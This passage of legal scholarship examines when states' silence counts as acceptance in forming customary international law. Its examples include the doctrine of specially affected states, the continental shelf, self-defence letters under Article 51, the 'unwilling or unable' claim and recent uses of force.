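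Norman and Trachtman, in *The Customary International Law Game*, ask instead whether self-interested states would obey custom at all. They use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, although both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In their example, two cooperating states get 3 each and two cheating states get 2 each. A state that cheats a cooperating partner gets 4 and leaves the partner with 1. If they play once, both cheat. If they play repeatedly with no known end, and one breach ends cooperation for good, then with these payoffs a state does at least as well by cooperating if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

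Norman and Trachtman extend this reasoning to many states. They assume that each state acts as a single unit, that everyone has the same information and that only the injured state retaliates. They also say they are more interested in how states enforce rules than in how states establish them. Their model therefore does not treat verbal protest separately, and it cannot show directly what silence means. It does help explain why bystanders stay silent. If only the injured state retaliates, a third state may value the rule highly and still do nothing when another state breaks it.

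In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), Goldsmith and Posner studied neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime and maritime jurisdiction. They concluded that most supposed rules of custom reflect states' coinciding interests, and that repeated dealings between pairs of states explain much of the rest. On this view, a silent state may simply have had no interest in objecting. Norman and Trachtman use their model to reply that a rule can work through self-interest, because a state that breaks it may lose future cooperation. They seem right, but defending custom's influence on behaviour does not make silence better evidence of what a state accepts.

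### Explanations offered afterwards

A lawyer relying on silence can reply that these motives matter little in court. Azaria lists good neighbourliness, politics and money among the explanations that judges have rarely accepted, citing the temple case and the recent one between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea. In the latter, the ICJ (2025) held by fourteen votes to one that the Bata text, which neither government had mentioned for years, was not a treaty with the force of law.

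Courts have good reason to be wary of such explanations, because almost any state that is losing a case can say it kept quiet for the sake of friendly relations, and the other side can seldom disprove it. Strictness may also make silence a better sign of acceptance over time, since governments that object have more reason to say so if they know judges will not listen to excuses. But this works only for governments that know an answer is expected and can bear the consequences of giving one. A state in Siam's position would probably have stayed silent anyway.

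A court's refusal to accept a state's explanation for its silence does not show that the explanation was false. Azaria argues that judges who have to award an island to one of two countries may need to presume that silence meant acceptance and risk a mistake. A lawyer asking whether a general rule exists does not face that pressure and can record that a state took no position. An explanation the state gave at the time deserves more weight than one it prepared for litigation.

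## Whose reaction counts

Switzerland ratified the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf although it has no coast. A lawyer using the convention as evidence of custom could hardly give that ratification as much weight as one from a state with an oil-rich seabed. So even after deciding what each state's protest, endorsement or silence means, the lawyer cannot combine these reactions by simply counting them. The International Law Commission asks whether the participating states are representative, given the various interests at stake and the different regions of the world. This leaves room to argue about which states' participation is essential to a new rule.

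### Participation in the *North Sea* cases

The idea that some states matter more than others for a particular rule goes back to the ICJ's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969). The Court rejected the Danish and Dutch argument that the equidistance method in the Convention on the Continental Shelf had become custom. But it accepted that very widespread and representative participation in a convention might be enough to make one of its rules custom, even after a short time, provided the participants included the states whose interests were "specially affected". It set the same condition for practice outside the convention.

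The Court thought too few states had ratified the convention, even allowing for landlocked states, which had no reason to join. Judge Lachs, in his dissent, preferred to compare the parties with the roughly seventy states that were exploring or exploiting a continental shelf, and so had the most obvious interest, rather than with all 130 states then existing. Heller (2018), in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, corrects his count of landlocked parties from five to seven. That leaves 32 of the 39 parties, so at most 46% of the seventy had joined.

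The Court also had only about fifteen examples of actual boundaries drawn by equidistance, a very small proportion of all the boundaries that states would eventually have to draw. More than half of the states concerned were or soon became parties to the convention, so they were presumably just applying it. The Commission therefore gives particular weight to how parties treat non-parties and to what non-parties do among themselves.

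The Court did not define "specially affected". Coastal states clearly qualified, but they did not all have the same interest in equidistance. West Germany's North Sea coast curves inwards, so equidistance lines drawn from its two land borders converge and leave it a small share of the seabed. It is unclear whether an objection from a state with such a coast should count for more than one from a state with a straight coast. According to Yeini (2018), in *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine*, the judgment is usually read to mean that acceptance by specially affected states is necessary for a rule but not sufficient. Yeini adds that such formulas do not specify how many of these states, or which ones, could stop a rule from forming.

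Wood proposed a provision on specially affected states in 2014 but then decided to deal with them in the commentary, according to an account that Heller quotes. The United States complained about the deletion. The Commission's 2016 commentary described the idea without using the term. The final version of 2018 uses the term and adds that it "should not be taken to refer to the relative power of States". In the United Nations' *Summary record of the 21st meeting* (2018), Czechia lists the role of specially affected states among the points on which governments still held different opinions.

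### The continental shelf after 1945

The law of the continental shelf is a good test of whose reactions matter, because it formed quickly and began with a single powerful state. On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States regarded the natural resources of the seabed and subsoil of its continental shelf as its own. The water above would remain high seas, open to everyone's ships. This legal claim was fairly precise, and it was new, because no treaty or established custom gave the United States such a right.

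Many governments responded with claims of their own. Mexico made one the following month, Argentina in 1946, Chile and Peru in 1947, and Saudi Arabia and several Gulf states under British protection in 1949. Britain and Venezuela had already agreed in 1942 to divide the seabed between Venezuela and Trinidad, then a British colony. Some of the new claims went much further than Truman's. Argentina claimed the sea above its shelf, and Chile and Peru claimed the sea out to 200 miles. In 1948 the United States protested against all three claims, and Britain protested against Chile's and Peru's.

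These protests make the lack of opposition to the narrower claim more informative, because they show that at least two governments with large fleets objected when a claim threatened fishing or navigation. Most coastal states also stood to gain the same right to their own shelf, so they quite likely agreed.

The silence of other states is harder to interpret. The United Nations had only 51 members at the end of 1945, and most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule, with no foreign ministry to make a claim or oppose one. Landlocked states lost any chance of sharing in the seabed, though few people at the time could have estimated its value. A leading American summary of the law, which Heller quotes, attributes the rule to coastal states' claims and "general acquiescence by other states", although mining beyond the territorial sea was not yet technologically feasible. States therefore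 accepted the rule before most of them could use it or knew what they would lose under it.

Lawyers disagreed about when the claims had become law. In 1950 Lauterpacht argued that they already had. In September 1951 the British judge Lord Asquith, who was arbitrating a dispute over an oil concession in Abu Dhabi, found the doctrine still too tentative to be an established rule. States adopted the convention in 1958. In 1969 the Court said that the convention's basic articles on the shelf had reflected settled or at least emerging custom, and it called Truman's proclamation the starting point of the law on the subject. The rule therefore took between five and thirteen years to form, depending on whose view one accepts, which is fast for custom.

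States had accepted that a coastal state owns the resources of its shelf, but this custom did not extend to a method, such as equidistance, for dividing a shelf between neighbours. Truman had proclaimed only that such boundaries should follow "equitable principles". The United States had not claimed a more precise rule, so other states could not have accepted one by staying silent.

#### Lauterpacht and the maritime powers

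Lauterpacht gave special weight to the United States and Britain, which he called the two "principal maritime Powers". As Azaria recounts, he first argued that their lead in claiming the seabed was authoritative from the outset because they had traditionally defended the freedom of the high seas and narrow territorial waters. He then widened the argument to uniform, frequent and unopposed claims by "traditionally law-abiding States" in a field that was "particularly their own".

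The narrow version has some merit. A government that normally benefits from open seas, and still supports an exception, has probably thought about the consequences. But the United States also had oil off its coasts, so supporting the exception was hardly against its interests. The wider version is much less convincing, because long experience at sea does not entitle some states to decide the law of the sea for the rest.

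The later history of the exclusive economic zone also counts against that view. Heller quotes the British scholar Maurice Mendelson, who notes that the major maritime powers did not initiate the zone and at first opposed it. Chile and Peru claimed 200 miles in 1947, and the United States and Britain protested. Thirty-five years later, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea included a 200-mile zone, though it gave coastal states fewer rights than Chile and Peru had originally claimed. Weaker states can evidently start a new rule too, but they may have to wait longer for other states to accept it.

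### Affected and affecting states

The United States has argued for a reading of the doctrine of specially affected states that favours those with the relevant capability. In 1995 it told the International Court of Justice that custom on nuclear weapons could not form over the objection of the states that had them, because those states were the most specially affected. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* applies the doctrine to states with a "distinctive history" in the matter. Heller finds the manual even more uncompromising than the 1995 statement, which left open whether one objecting state was enough to block a rule.

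It is reasonable to listen to the states most involved in an activity, because they have practical experience of it, produce more of the evidence, and lose the most if the law restricts it. A rule on submarine warfare would probably have little effect if every state with submarines rejected it.

Yeini calls states whose conduct affects others "specially-affecting states", which describes them better than "affected" does. If a state claimed a right to fly drones over damaged nuclear power stations, states with long-range drones would be affecting, those with ageing reactors would be affected, and a few would be both.

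*New Essay* (2017), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris introducing Heller's article, calls the American approach "fatally flawed". Heller argues that a coherent doctrine would give the Global South, broadly the poorer and formerly colonized countries, significant power over custom. His notes collect examples proposed by other lawyers. One is that poorer countries are specially affected by asylum law because they receive the most asylum claims. Another is that weak states might be specially affected by the law on force because they are more vulnerable to military force. Two dissenting judges in the 1996 nuclear weapons case thought that every state was affected by a weapon that could destroy them all.

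Giving weight to the states that a practice harms can favour rich states as well as poor ones. In the early 1970s Iceland extended its exclusive fishing zone to fifty miles, which shut British and West German trawlers out of grounds they had long used. Britain and West Germany, which were among the richest countries in Europe, both protested. When the dispute reached the Court in 1974, Judge Sture Petrén wrote in dissent that states whose interests such zones threatened had constantly protested. In his view, those protests alone prevented a customary right to the wider zone, because the affected states had not accepted it.

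The International Law Commission includes both groups in its examples. It would look at coastal states and the states whose flags the ships fly for a rule on navigation, and at countries that export capital and those that receive it for a rule on foreign investment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) did something similar for humanitarian relief in its 2005 study of the customary law of war, counting both the states that often provide aid and those whose people need it.

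The best reading seems to be that a customary right must be accepted both by the states that exercise it and by the states that have to tolerate it. If only the first group accepts it, it is still just a demand. This requirement makes rules harder to establish where the two groups want different things, as capital exporters and host countries often have. That disadvantage is acceptable, because in such cases there may be no general agreement to find.

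It is also uncertain whether a state must already be affected to count as specially affected. The ICRC counted states still developing blinding laser weapons as specially affected by a rule on those weapons. Thirlway, writing in 1972 about outer space, included states that "potentially" controlled the necessary resources. Very few countries could exploit a deep continental shelf in 1945, yet nobody would now say that only they had an interest in the rule. For a new technology, a test based on present capability would let the first few states to acquire it shape the law before others could take part.

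#### Extra weight without a veto

*Beyond Headcounts* (2025), a Völkerrechtsblog post by the researcher Stanislau Lashkevich, seeks a middle way in the law of war. It would give more weight to states with sustained experience of the activity in question, but only if they have been open about their legal views and several of them agree, so that no single state could block a rule.

Lashkevich applies this to reprisals against civilians, which are otherwise unlawful attacks that a state makes to force an enemy to stop its own violations. A 1977 treaty that binds the great majority of states bans them. The United States never joined the treaty and has long said that it keeps a right of reprisal in extreme cases. Britain joined with a reservation that preserves the option as a last resort. Lashkevich sums up the dissenters' position as "no veto, but no crystallization either" and concludes that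 the ban's customary status is contested, although the number of states bound by the treaty would by itself suggest that the ban is custom.

That phrase is a significant concession, because if a few experienced military powers can together keep a rule from becoming custom, they have a collective veto. The test also measures experience of conducting operations, so it gives no extra weight to countries whose civilians have been the targets. The requirement of openness is more useful, because a government that wants its opposition to count should at least have to say what it thinks the law is. That requirement could be applied to any group of states.

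### States that cannot easily object

B. S. Chimni, an Indian scholar and prominent critic of how international law treats poorer countries, thinks the specially affected states doctrine serves the powerful. According to Sulaiman (2025), in *Reimagining the SASD*, Chimni sees it and the persistent objector rule as two of several tools that advance the Global North's interests and marginalize the Global South when custom forms. In theory every state's practice matters, but richer states can call themselves specially affected and so discount the practice of others.

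The American position on nuclear weapons fits this description well. The Commission's commentary has a sentence about relative power that is meant to exclude this argument, but governments can still make it. The sentence also does not deal with silence, where the inequality may be greater. A rich state can have lawyers read foreign decrees and draft protests, while a poor one may say nothing, and other states may later treat its silence as acceptance.

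Portugal raised this problem at the United Nations in October 2018. It called for "extreme caution" in treating a failure to react as acceptance, because this could place an excessive burden on states without the means to respond. It thought the Commission's redrafting had not removed the danger of unintended inequality. At the same meeting, Mauritius said that some African and Pacific island states lacked the capacity to engage fully with the Commission's work. The Commission's long annual report usually came out in mid-September, when delegations were busy preparing for the General Assembly's high-level meetings. A government that struggles to reply to the Commission's requests is unlikely to follow every other state's legal claims.

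George Galindo and Cesar Yip, whom Heller cites, point out that lawyers can more easily obtain documents showing the practice of Western states than that of Third World states. Some Third World states that seem silent may therefore have reacted in documents that researchers haven't found.

#### How far "in a position to react" helps

The Commission counts a state's silence only if the state was "in a position to react". On a generous reading, a state whose ministry has two overworked lawyers does not meet that condition. The Commission does not say so, and the temple case supports the opposite view. Azaria suggests that courts are reluctant to adopt the generous reading because a poor state could then escape acquiescence altogether for as long as it stayed poor.

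Her alternative is to consider a state's means when deciding what it should have known. This would help a country that had plausibly missed a claim, but not one that knew of the claim and could not spare anyone to answer it or could not risk the quarrel.

Discounting a poor state's silence does not free the state from a rule of general custom, which binds every state except a persistent objector. If enough other states accept the claim, the poor state is bound even though nobody treated it as having agreed. Its real protection is the requirement that practice and acceptance be representative. A lawyer who sets aside the silence of forty poor countries therefore has to ask whether the remaining states are still representative. If they are nearly all rich, no general rule has been shown. *A Melting Snowball*, an article on custom that applies only among some states, raises the possibility that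 certain rules the Court has recognized as general custom do not meet this standard.

States with few resources can still object by acting together. The Commission accepts joint statements, so a regional group can circulate one carefully drafted objection on behalf of all its members. Developing countries had pressed for statements and General Assembly resolutions to count so that they could take an equal part in making law. A joint statement is also better evidence than a shared silence, because each government has at least agreed to put its name to a text.

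### Obligations owed to all states

Most of the cases on silence concern a claim that plainly harms one country. But some obligations are owed to every state, or to every party to a treaty. Lawyers call the first kind obligations *erga omnes*, and the bans on genocide and aggressive force are standard examples. Under articles the Commission adopted in 2001, any state may call a violator to account for breaching such an obligation, even if that state was not injured.

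No international court has decided whether every state is expected to speak when someone claims a new exception to one of these rules. One could argue that it is, because the obligation is owed to all states, so the claim affects the rights of all, and any state that stays silent has acquiesced in it. Azaria rejects this conclusion for two reasons.

Her first point is that a state entitled to complain is not necessarily expected to. A state may choose whether to hold another responsible for a breach, and ordinarily loses nothing by leaving it to others. But it does lose something when its silence amounts to acquiescence. Applying the rules on responsibility to lawmaking would therefore turn a free choice into something close to a burden.

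The second reason is that requiring every state to react to every claimed exception would defeat the purpose of making these obligations collective, which was to protect them better. The ordinary silence of distant governments would count as acceptance, and the most important rules would become the easiest to weaken.

Whether an exception appears generally accepted can depend on which silent states were expected to respond. Suppose one of the UN's 193 members claims a new exception to a rule owed to all, nine others endorse it, fifteen protest and 168 say nothing. If every state was expected to respond, and the other conditions for acquiescence were met, 178 states would appear to accept the exception against fifteen, which looks like broad acceptance. If only twelve of the silent states had particular reason to respond, the count would be 22 to fifteen, which is too few for general acceptance,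 and the other 156 states would have taken no position.

Azaria's second reason seems the stronger. The first shows that a right to complain does not automatically create an expectation of protest, but not that there should be no such expectation. States are always free not to protest, even when a neighbour moves a boundary, and they can still lose by staying silent. The second reason explains why the law should be slower to infer acceptance from silence here. Its drawback is that the law would be equally slow to do so when a change made a collective obligation stricter. States that want such a change would have to get others to endorse it openly, which does not seem too much to ask for rules of this importance.

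Azaria argues that a state, even a third state, may be expected to react if the circumstances give that state in particular a reason to speak. The direct victim is clearly expected to react. On the use of force, she adds that states in the region of the victim or the acting state may be expected to as well. She says that members of the Security Council have a non-legal duty to assess the justifications put to them, and that a state that asks to take part in a Council debate should use it to oppose any new justification it does not accept.

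These criteria are sensible, though location is less reliable than the other two. A country next door to a state that has just used force has good reason to care about the law, but it may also have good reason to be afraid. If so, its silence is weak evidence of acceptance, even if others clearly expected it to speak. A government that has chosen to join a public debate will find it harder to explain why it said nothing about the legal claim under discussion.

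## Silence about new justifications for using force

The use of force is the best test of these ideas about silence, because states that fight in self-defence have to report it. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars members from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. A state acting in self-defence must report to the Council immediately. It usually does so by writing to the Council's president, and the letter becomes public, often within days, according to *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025), a Just Security article by the think tank Security Council Report.

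Some governments have used these letters to claim a right to strike armed groups inside a country that has not itself attacked them, or to strike before an attack has happened. Article 51 does not clearly give them either right. Most other governments do not reply to the letters.

### Who reads the letters

The fullest list of the letters is Harvard Law School's catalogue of more than 400. In *Quantum of Silence*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) tried to include every apparent self-defence report from the UN's founding in October 1945 to the end of 2018. They recorded details such as each report's date, the state that sent it and whether the alleged attacker was a state or an armed group.

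The pace has since increased. The Harvard total averages five or six letters a year, whereas Mexico, the most persistent critic of the practice, counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 between 2021 and January 2025, or nearly twenty a year. The two counts may not be strictly comparable.

The researchers had good reason to call the reports "apparent", because some of the letters did not cite Article 51. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council*, found eight letters reporting self-defence in that period and two doubtful ones. Seven of the eight cited Article 51. In the other, sent two weeks after the event, the United States reported destroying at least one Iranian drone near the Strait of Hormuz and invoked an "inherent right of self-defence" without mentioning the Charter. The two doubtful letters came from Israel and mentioned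 neither "self-defence" nor Article 51.

States send no letter about some other uses of force. India described its 2019 airstrike in Pakistan as a "non-military pre-emptive action" and did not claim self-defence. Of the 75 listed partners in the American-led coalition against Islamic State (ISIL), an armed group that held much of Syria and Iraq, only eleven had sent letters, though many of the 75 probably never used force. A catalogue of letters therefore records claims, and a lawyer cannot use it to count how often states have used force.

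Governments also have to know about a letter before their silence can mean anything. Azaria would presume that the Council's fifteen members know of it as soon as it is available in the UN's online system. For the other 178 members, she would wait until the UN Secretariat includes it in its official digest, the *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council*, which is the most systematic way for them to find out. *Mexico's position paper on the interpretation and application of Article 51* (2025), published by the United Nations, says that the digest often lags behind, that nobody circulates the letters to all members, and that finding one in the UN's document system requires specific information about it. The Council left ten reports undiscussed in 2020, seven in 2021, one in 2022 and four in 2023. A Mexican diplomat once said that his delegation did not know whether the Council did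 anything with the letters beyond acting as a "filing office".

Azaria's approach is generous to states outside the Council. A document that anyone can download is public in the ordinary sense. In *Fisheries*, publication was enough for the Court to presume that Britain knew of Norway's decree, though Britain also had a fishing fleet in the area. A better comparison is Equatorial Guinea's 1970 decree on its islands, which the United Nations circulated to every member. A state reporting self-defence could ask for the same treatment, as Mexico did when it asked for its position paper to be circulated as a document of both the General Assembly and the Security Council. A government that writes only to the Council meets its duty under the Charter but passes up an easy way to ask the other 178 states for a response.

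### What the Harvard study found

Lewis and colleagues define silence in the usual way, as the lack of a publicly discernible response, but apply the definition to the Security Council as well as to individual states.

They conclude mainly that "there is no quantum of silence that has clear doctrinal force", meaning that no particular number of silent states or length of silence is enough by itself to change the law on the use of force. They accept that what they call "qualified silence" may sometimes have legal effects, but they propose a strong but rebuttable presumption that silence alone is not acceptance.

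The Harvard presumption is compatible with Azaria's view that acquiescence is itself a presumption, though the two may look opposed. Azaria presumes acceptance only after a lawyer has shown that the state knew of a clear claim and should have answered it. The Harvard presumption applies before that has been shown. However, it gives a lawyer little help in deciding what would rebut it, and Lewis and colleagues concede that the precise conditions are unclear.

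Lewis and colleagues also found that other scholars who treat silence as legally significant usually do so to support wider rights to use force. They list eleven military operations about which scholars have made arguments based on silence, from Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda to the campaign against ISIL in Syria.

At least some of these silences were far from complete. Colombia's attack on a rebel camp inside Ecuador in March 2008 is on the list, but Ecuador wrote to the president of the Security Council that month, and Mexico cites the letter as evidence against the wider reading of self-defence. Syria also wrote to the Council in 2015 to contest the legal basis of the campaign on its territory. Scholars may have meant only that third states or the Council did not respond. Even so, "silence" was a misleading description, because the governments with most reason to object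 had objected.

Elisabeth Schweiger examined a much larger body of material, more than 900 UN debates on targeted killing, which is a state's deliberate killing of a selected person who is not in its custody. Her findings contradict the view of scholars who had read other states' silence about the practice as acceptance. Examining debates on the whole subject is a sensible way to check such a reading, since a delegation may say nothing in the week after a strike and object months later in a discussion of something else.

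Some reported silences may also be gaps in the record. Azaria points out that the press concentrates on a few states, and that a scholar who reports that the rest said nothing may in effect silence them. This bias favours the state that used force, because objections from governments that get little attention are the most likely to go unrecorded.

### The "unwilling or unable" claim

The most contested new justification is the "unwilling or unable" claim. Its supporters say that a state attacked by an armed group based in another state may use force against the group there without the host state's consent if the host government will not or cannot stop the group. The United States relied on this argument in a September 2014 letter to the Council about its airstrikes in Syria, writing that the Syrian government could not and would not confront ISIL's safe havens effectively.

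Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, reviewed incidents and official statements since 1945. They listed ten states that had endorsed the test explicitly and three that had endorsed it implicitly. Another ten entries were ambiguous, including one that covered a group of Arab states. They found six objectors: Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba, Brazil and Mexico.

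The study classified a state as an explicit supporter if it had clearly invoked the test even once, whatever it did on other occasions. A state that criticised others for relying on the test did not count as an objector if it had earlier used force on similar grounds itself. This method usefully shows the most support each state has ever given, but it is a poor measure of consistent practice. Russia, for example, is classified as an explicit supporter, although in 2018 a Russian representative dismissed the coalition's original justification in Syria as "awkward references to self-defence against terrorism".

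Some of the endorsements were also hard for other governments to notice. Britain's letters to the Security Council about Syria did not expressly mention the test, though the prime minister, David Cameron, set it out in Parliament. The evidence for the Czech Republic includes its defence ministry's reply to a questionnaire from two researchers, which other governments could not reasonably be expected to protest against.

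Chachko and Deeks wrote of "a growing number" of supporters, while Mexico's United Nations paper refers to "only a handful", but the two groups are about the same size. Chachko and Deeks counted thirteen explicit or implicit supporters, and Mexico counted at least thirteen states that had reported military action beyond what Mexico thinks Article 51 allows.

#### Whether the claim is new

Supporters can reply that they do not need to rely on other states' silence, because the right already existed. John Bellinger, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2006 that more than a century of practice supported it. He relied on the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned a ship that had been supplying Canadian rebels. In his account, both governments accepted that a state could respond in this way to private attackers whom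 the host state did not control, and disputed only the facts. France has noted that the text of Article 51 requires the victim of an armed attack to be a state but does not define the attacker.

If this is right, other states' silence would not have to create an exception. Instead, opponents would have to show that the Charter had taken away an old right. Mexico argues that it did. It reads the *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986 and two later decisions of the Court as limiting self-defence to attacks by states, or by groups whose acts the law attributes to a state.

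The older practice is weak evidence about a treaty that states adopted to restrict force. John Stevenson, one of Bellinger's predecessors, acknowledged this in 1970 when he defended the American operation in Cambodia. He cited historical precedents but conceded that the Charter had "changed the situation" by imposing new limits. The French point is harder to answer from the text alone, and much of the argument therefore depends on what states have done and said since 1945.

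### Mexico's meeting in 2021

In February 2021 Mexico, then an elected member of the Security Council, held an informal online meeting to ask governments what they thought Article 51 meant. Any UN member could attend, and each speaker had three minutes. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico* (De la Fuente, 2021) records that 33 states besides Mexico spoke, including all but one of the Council's other members.

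Adil Haque sorted the statements in an essay for Just Security, an American website on law and policy. Nine states, including Australia, Turkey, Britain and the United States, asserted a broad right to use force against armed groups abroad. Brazil, China, Mexico and Sri Lanka rejected such a right unless the host state consented. Austria took a position in between, and seven others, including France, India and Russia, were hard to classify. The remaining thirteen speakers either did not address the question or said nothing from which he could reliably infer a view. The other 159 UN members did not speak.

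Comparing this with the 2016 list shows how much depends on the occasion that a researcher chooses.

| State | Chachko and Deeks, 2016 | Just Security, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Explicit support | Ambiguous |
| Iran | Implicit support | Did not address the question |
| Denmark | Ambiguous | Broad right to use force |
| Syria | Objector | No view could be inferred |
| Ecuador | Objector | No view could be inferred |

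Syria had been protesting for years against foreign airstrikes on its territory and was very unlikely to have changed its view. But someone who read only the 2021 statements would have to record Syria as having no clear position.

The nine supporters also disagreed with one another. Australia, Estonia, the Netherlands and Britain required an actual or imminent attack. The United States did not mention imminence, and in 2016 it had said that a state already lawfully fighting a group need not reassess imminence before each new strike. The Netherlands said that an armed attack must reach a certain scale, but the United States treats any illegal use of force as enough. The day after the meeting, American aircraft bombed facilities in Syria used by Iraqi militias. In its letter to the Council, the United States wrote that Syria was unwilling or unable to prevent the militias from using its territory,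 but did not suggest that any attack had come from Syria.

Under Azaria's requirement of consistency, these differences are enough to stop silence from changing the law. A supporter could answer that silence applies at least to the narrowest version, on which all nine agree. That seems fair in principle, but it would not help the United States much, because the narrowest version would probably not cover the strikes of February 2021.

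#### What the participants said about silence

De la Fuente reported that most of the participating states thought silence should not be interpreted as acquiescence in self-defence claims. The summary came from Mexico, which wanted this result, but Mexico attached the speakers' written statements so that others could check it. The remark serves as general notice that the governments holding this view do not accept a claim merely because they have not answered it, but it does not represent the views of the 159 absent states.

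The meeting may also have made future silence slightly more informative. Mexico asked the United Nations to circulate the statements to every member, which weakened one of the excuses for silence on which Mexico itself relies. A government can still plausibly say that it missed a particular letter, but since March 2021 it has been harder to say that it has never heard of the "unwilling or unable" claim.

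Mexico has since tried to move the discussion to a General Assembly committee that deals with the Charter. The committee works by consensus, and Mexico says a minority of states, all of which have invoked the doctrine, have kept the subject off its agenda. It would be odd to let those states rely on the silence of governments they had prevented from discussing the claim there.

Some apparently silent states have spoken through groups. In 2018 the 33 members of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States expressed concern at the growing number of Article 51 letters and called for an open debate. The Non-Aligned Movement, with 120 members, has consistently rejected self-defence before an armed attack occurs. These statements are valuable evidence, but neither quite rejects the "unwilling or unable" claim, and members do not always share their group's position. India belongs to the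 movement, yet it told Mexico's meeting that an imminent attack by an armed group could compel a state to strike pre-emptively.

### Agreement to change the Charter

A wider right of self-defence could become law if states accepted it as a new rule of custom or came to agree on a new reading of the Charter. Azaria adds that their practice might also modify the Charter itself.

The second route depends on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31(3)(b), anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about its meaning. For the Charter, this means the agreement of all UN members. Silence can form part of such an agreement, but one clear and maintained objection should be enough to show that no agreement exists. Custom, by contrast, requires only general acceptance, so it can form despite a few objectors.

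Whether silence counts as acceptance matters less here than the scholarly attention to it suggests. Even if all 159 absent states, and every state whose position was unclear at the 2021 meeting, accepted the "unwilling or unable" claim, Brazil, China, Mexico and Sri Lanka would still have rejected it, so the parties to the UN Charter would not have agreed to reinterpret Article 51. Haque reaches the same conclusion from the division of opinion at the meeting. Supporters could rely on custom instead, but a wider customary right would not obviously release UN members from their obligations under the Charter.

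The ban on force is also usually regarded as a peremptory norm, like the ban on genocide. Azaria argues that widening an exception to such a norm requires acceptance by the international community of states as a whole. Silence could contribute to that acceptance only if the claim were very clear and consistent, every state had heard of it, and a universal debate gave them all reason to respond. Her example is a legal debate in the General Assembly in which a broad and representative group of states asserts the same detailed claim. Mexico's meeting fell far short of this, since only a sixth of the UN's members spoke and the supporters disagreed about the content of the right.

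The higher standard makes practical sense because wrongly finding acceptance does more harm when the rule concerns force. If a court wrongly finds that a state accepted a neighbour's fishing limits, the state loses some fishing rights, whereas a mistaken finding that states have accepted a new ground for war exposes any of them to lawful attack, including those that never noticed the claim. The drawback is that the law adapts slowly. Haque thinks that states could responsibly extend self-defence to exceptionally dangerous groups such as ISIL, but complains that most of them "can't be bothered" to develop the law. A strict standard leaves that choice to them rather than to a few active governments.

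### When breaches go unopposed

Even if silence does not create a new exception, it may help the old rule lapse through disuse (desuetude). Desuetude does not require a precise legal claim, so it may occur even when the acting state has not made a claim definite enough for other states to accept.

A state that pleads self-defence still affirms the prohibition on force, so the growing number of Article 51 letters is not in itself a sign that the rule has fallen into disuse. Uses of force with a vague justification, or with none addressed to other states, are more worrying. After an American strike on an alleged drug-smuggling boat in the Caribbean in September 2025, President Trump invoked self-defence and the "unwilling or unable" argument in a report to Congress. India used the language of self-defence to describe its military operation in Pakistan in May 2025 but sent the Security Council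 no formal letter.

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A survey of reactions published by Just Security collects what states said at the Security Council two days later. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, called the raid a "law enforcement operation" and denied that there was a war against Venezuela. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he was deeply concerned that states had not respected international law. According to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026), many European members condemned the raid softly or indirectly, if at all, and most of the strong criticism came from China, Pakistan and Russia.

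The European reaction is poor evidence that a new exception exists. Waltz described the raid as something other than war and did not, in those remarks, assert a new right to use force, so governments that stayed quiet had no such right to accept. If other states used the same description for their own raids, it could become a claim that the ban on force does not cover police operations abroad, which would give governments something definite to oppose.

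On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Israel's defence ministry announced a "preemptive strike" (Just Security, *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and condemned both the attack and Iran's subsequent strikes on neighbouring countries. In *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026), Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen saw a "momentous gap" between international lawyers, who broadly agreed that the operation was illegal, and many states, whose reactions were mild or even supportive. They attributed part of the gap to friendship with the United States, hostility to Iran and Iran's own unlawful response, and thought it might also reflect a deeper crisis in the law.

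A reply, Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, rejects the idea that the attack expressed an understandable frustration with the rules. But it accepts that some prominent states' failure to condemn the attack outright is a profound challenge, because the strength of international law depends on states' willingness to insist on it.

If a government kept quiet because it needed American protection, its silence is very weak evidence that it thought the attack lawful. But whatever its reason, one fewer government is defending the ban. A rule could in theory wear away while most governments still privately believed in it, though only if other states stopped objecting too.

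The law on force does not seem to have reached that point. Three weeks after the attack on Iran, Azaria judged that the ban was not close to lapsing. China, Pakistan and Russia had objected strongly over Venezuela. Russia's criticism is less persuasive because Russia had cited Article 51 when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but it still appealed to the rule in both cases.

Governments that do not want to accuse an ally can defend the rule in general terms. Haque thought Mexico's meeting valuable because states could give their view of the law there without being asked to judge a particular attack. Security Council Report has suggested another such meeting, guidelines on what Article 51 letters should contain, and a public database that the UN would update as each letter arrived. With such a database, far fewer governments could explain their silence by saying that they had not known about a letter.

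## Silence about cyber operations

A state that reports its use of force in a letter under Article 51 identifies itself and gives a legal reason for acting. A government that breaks into foreign computer networks rarely does either. To make a legal protest, the victim therefore has to notice the intrusion, work out which state was behind it, decide whether to reveal how it knows, and say which rule that state broke. If it stops at any of these steps, it makes no such protest, and outsiders often cannot tell where it stopped. Hollis (2021), in *A Brief Primer on International Law and Cyberspace*, counts silence among the five main problems in this field of law, alongside attribution and accountability.

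### Between an intrusion and a legal complaint

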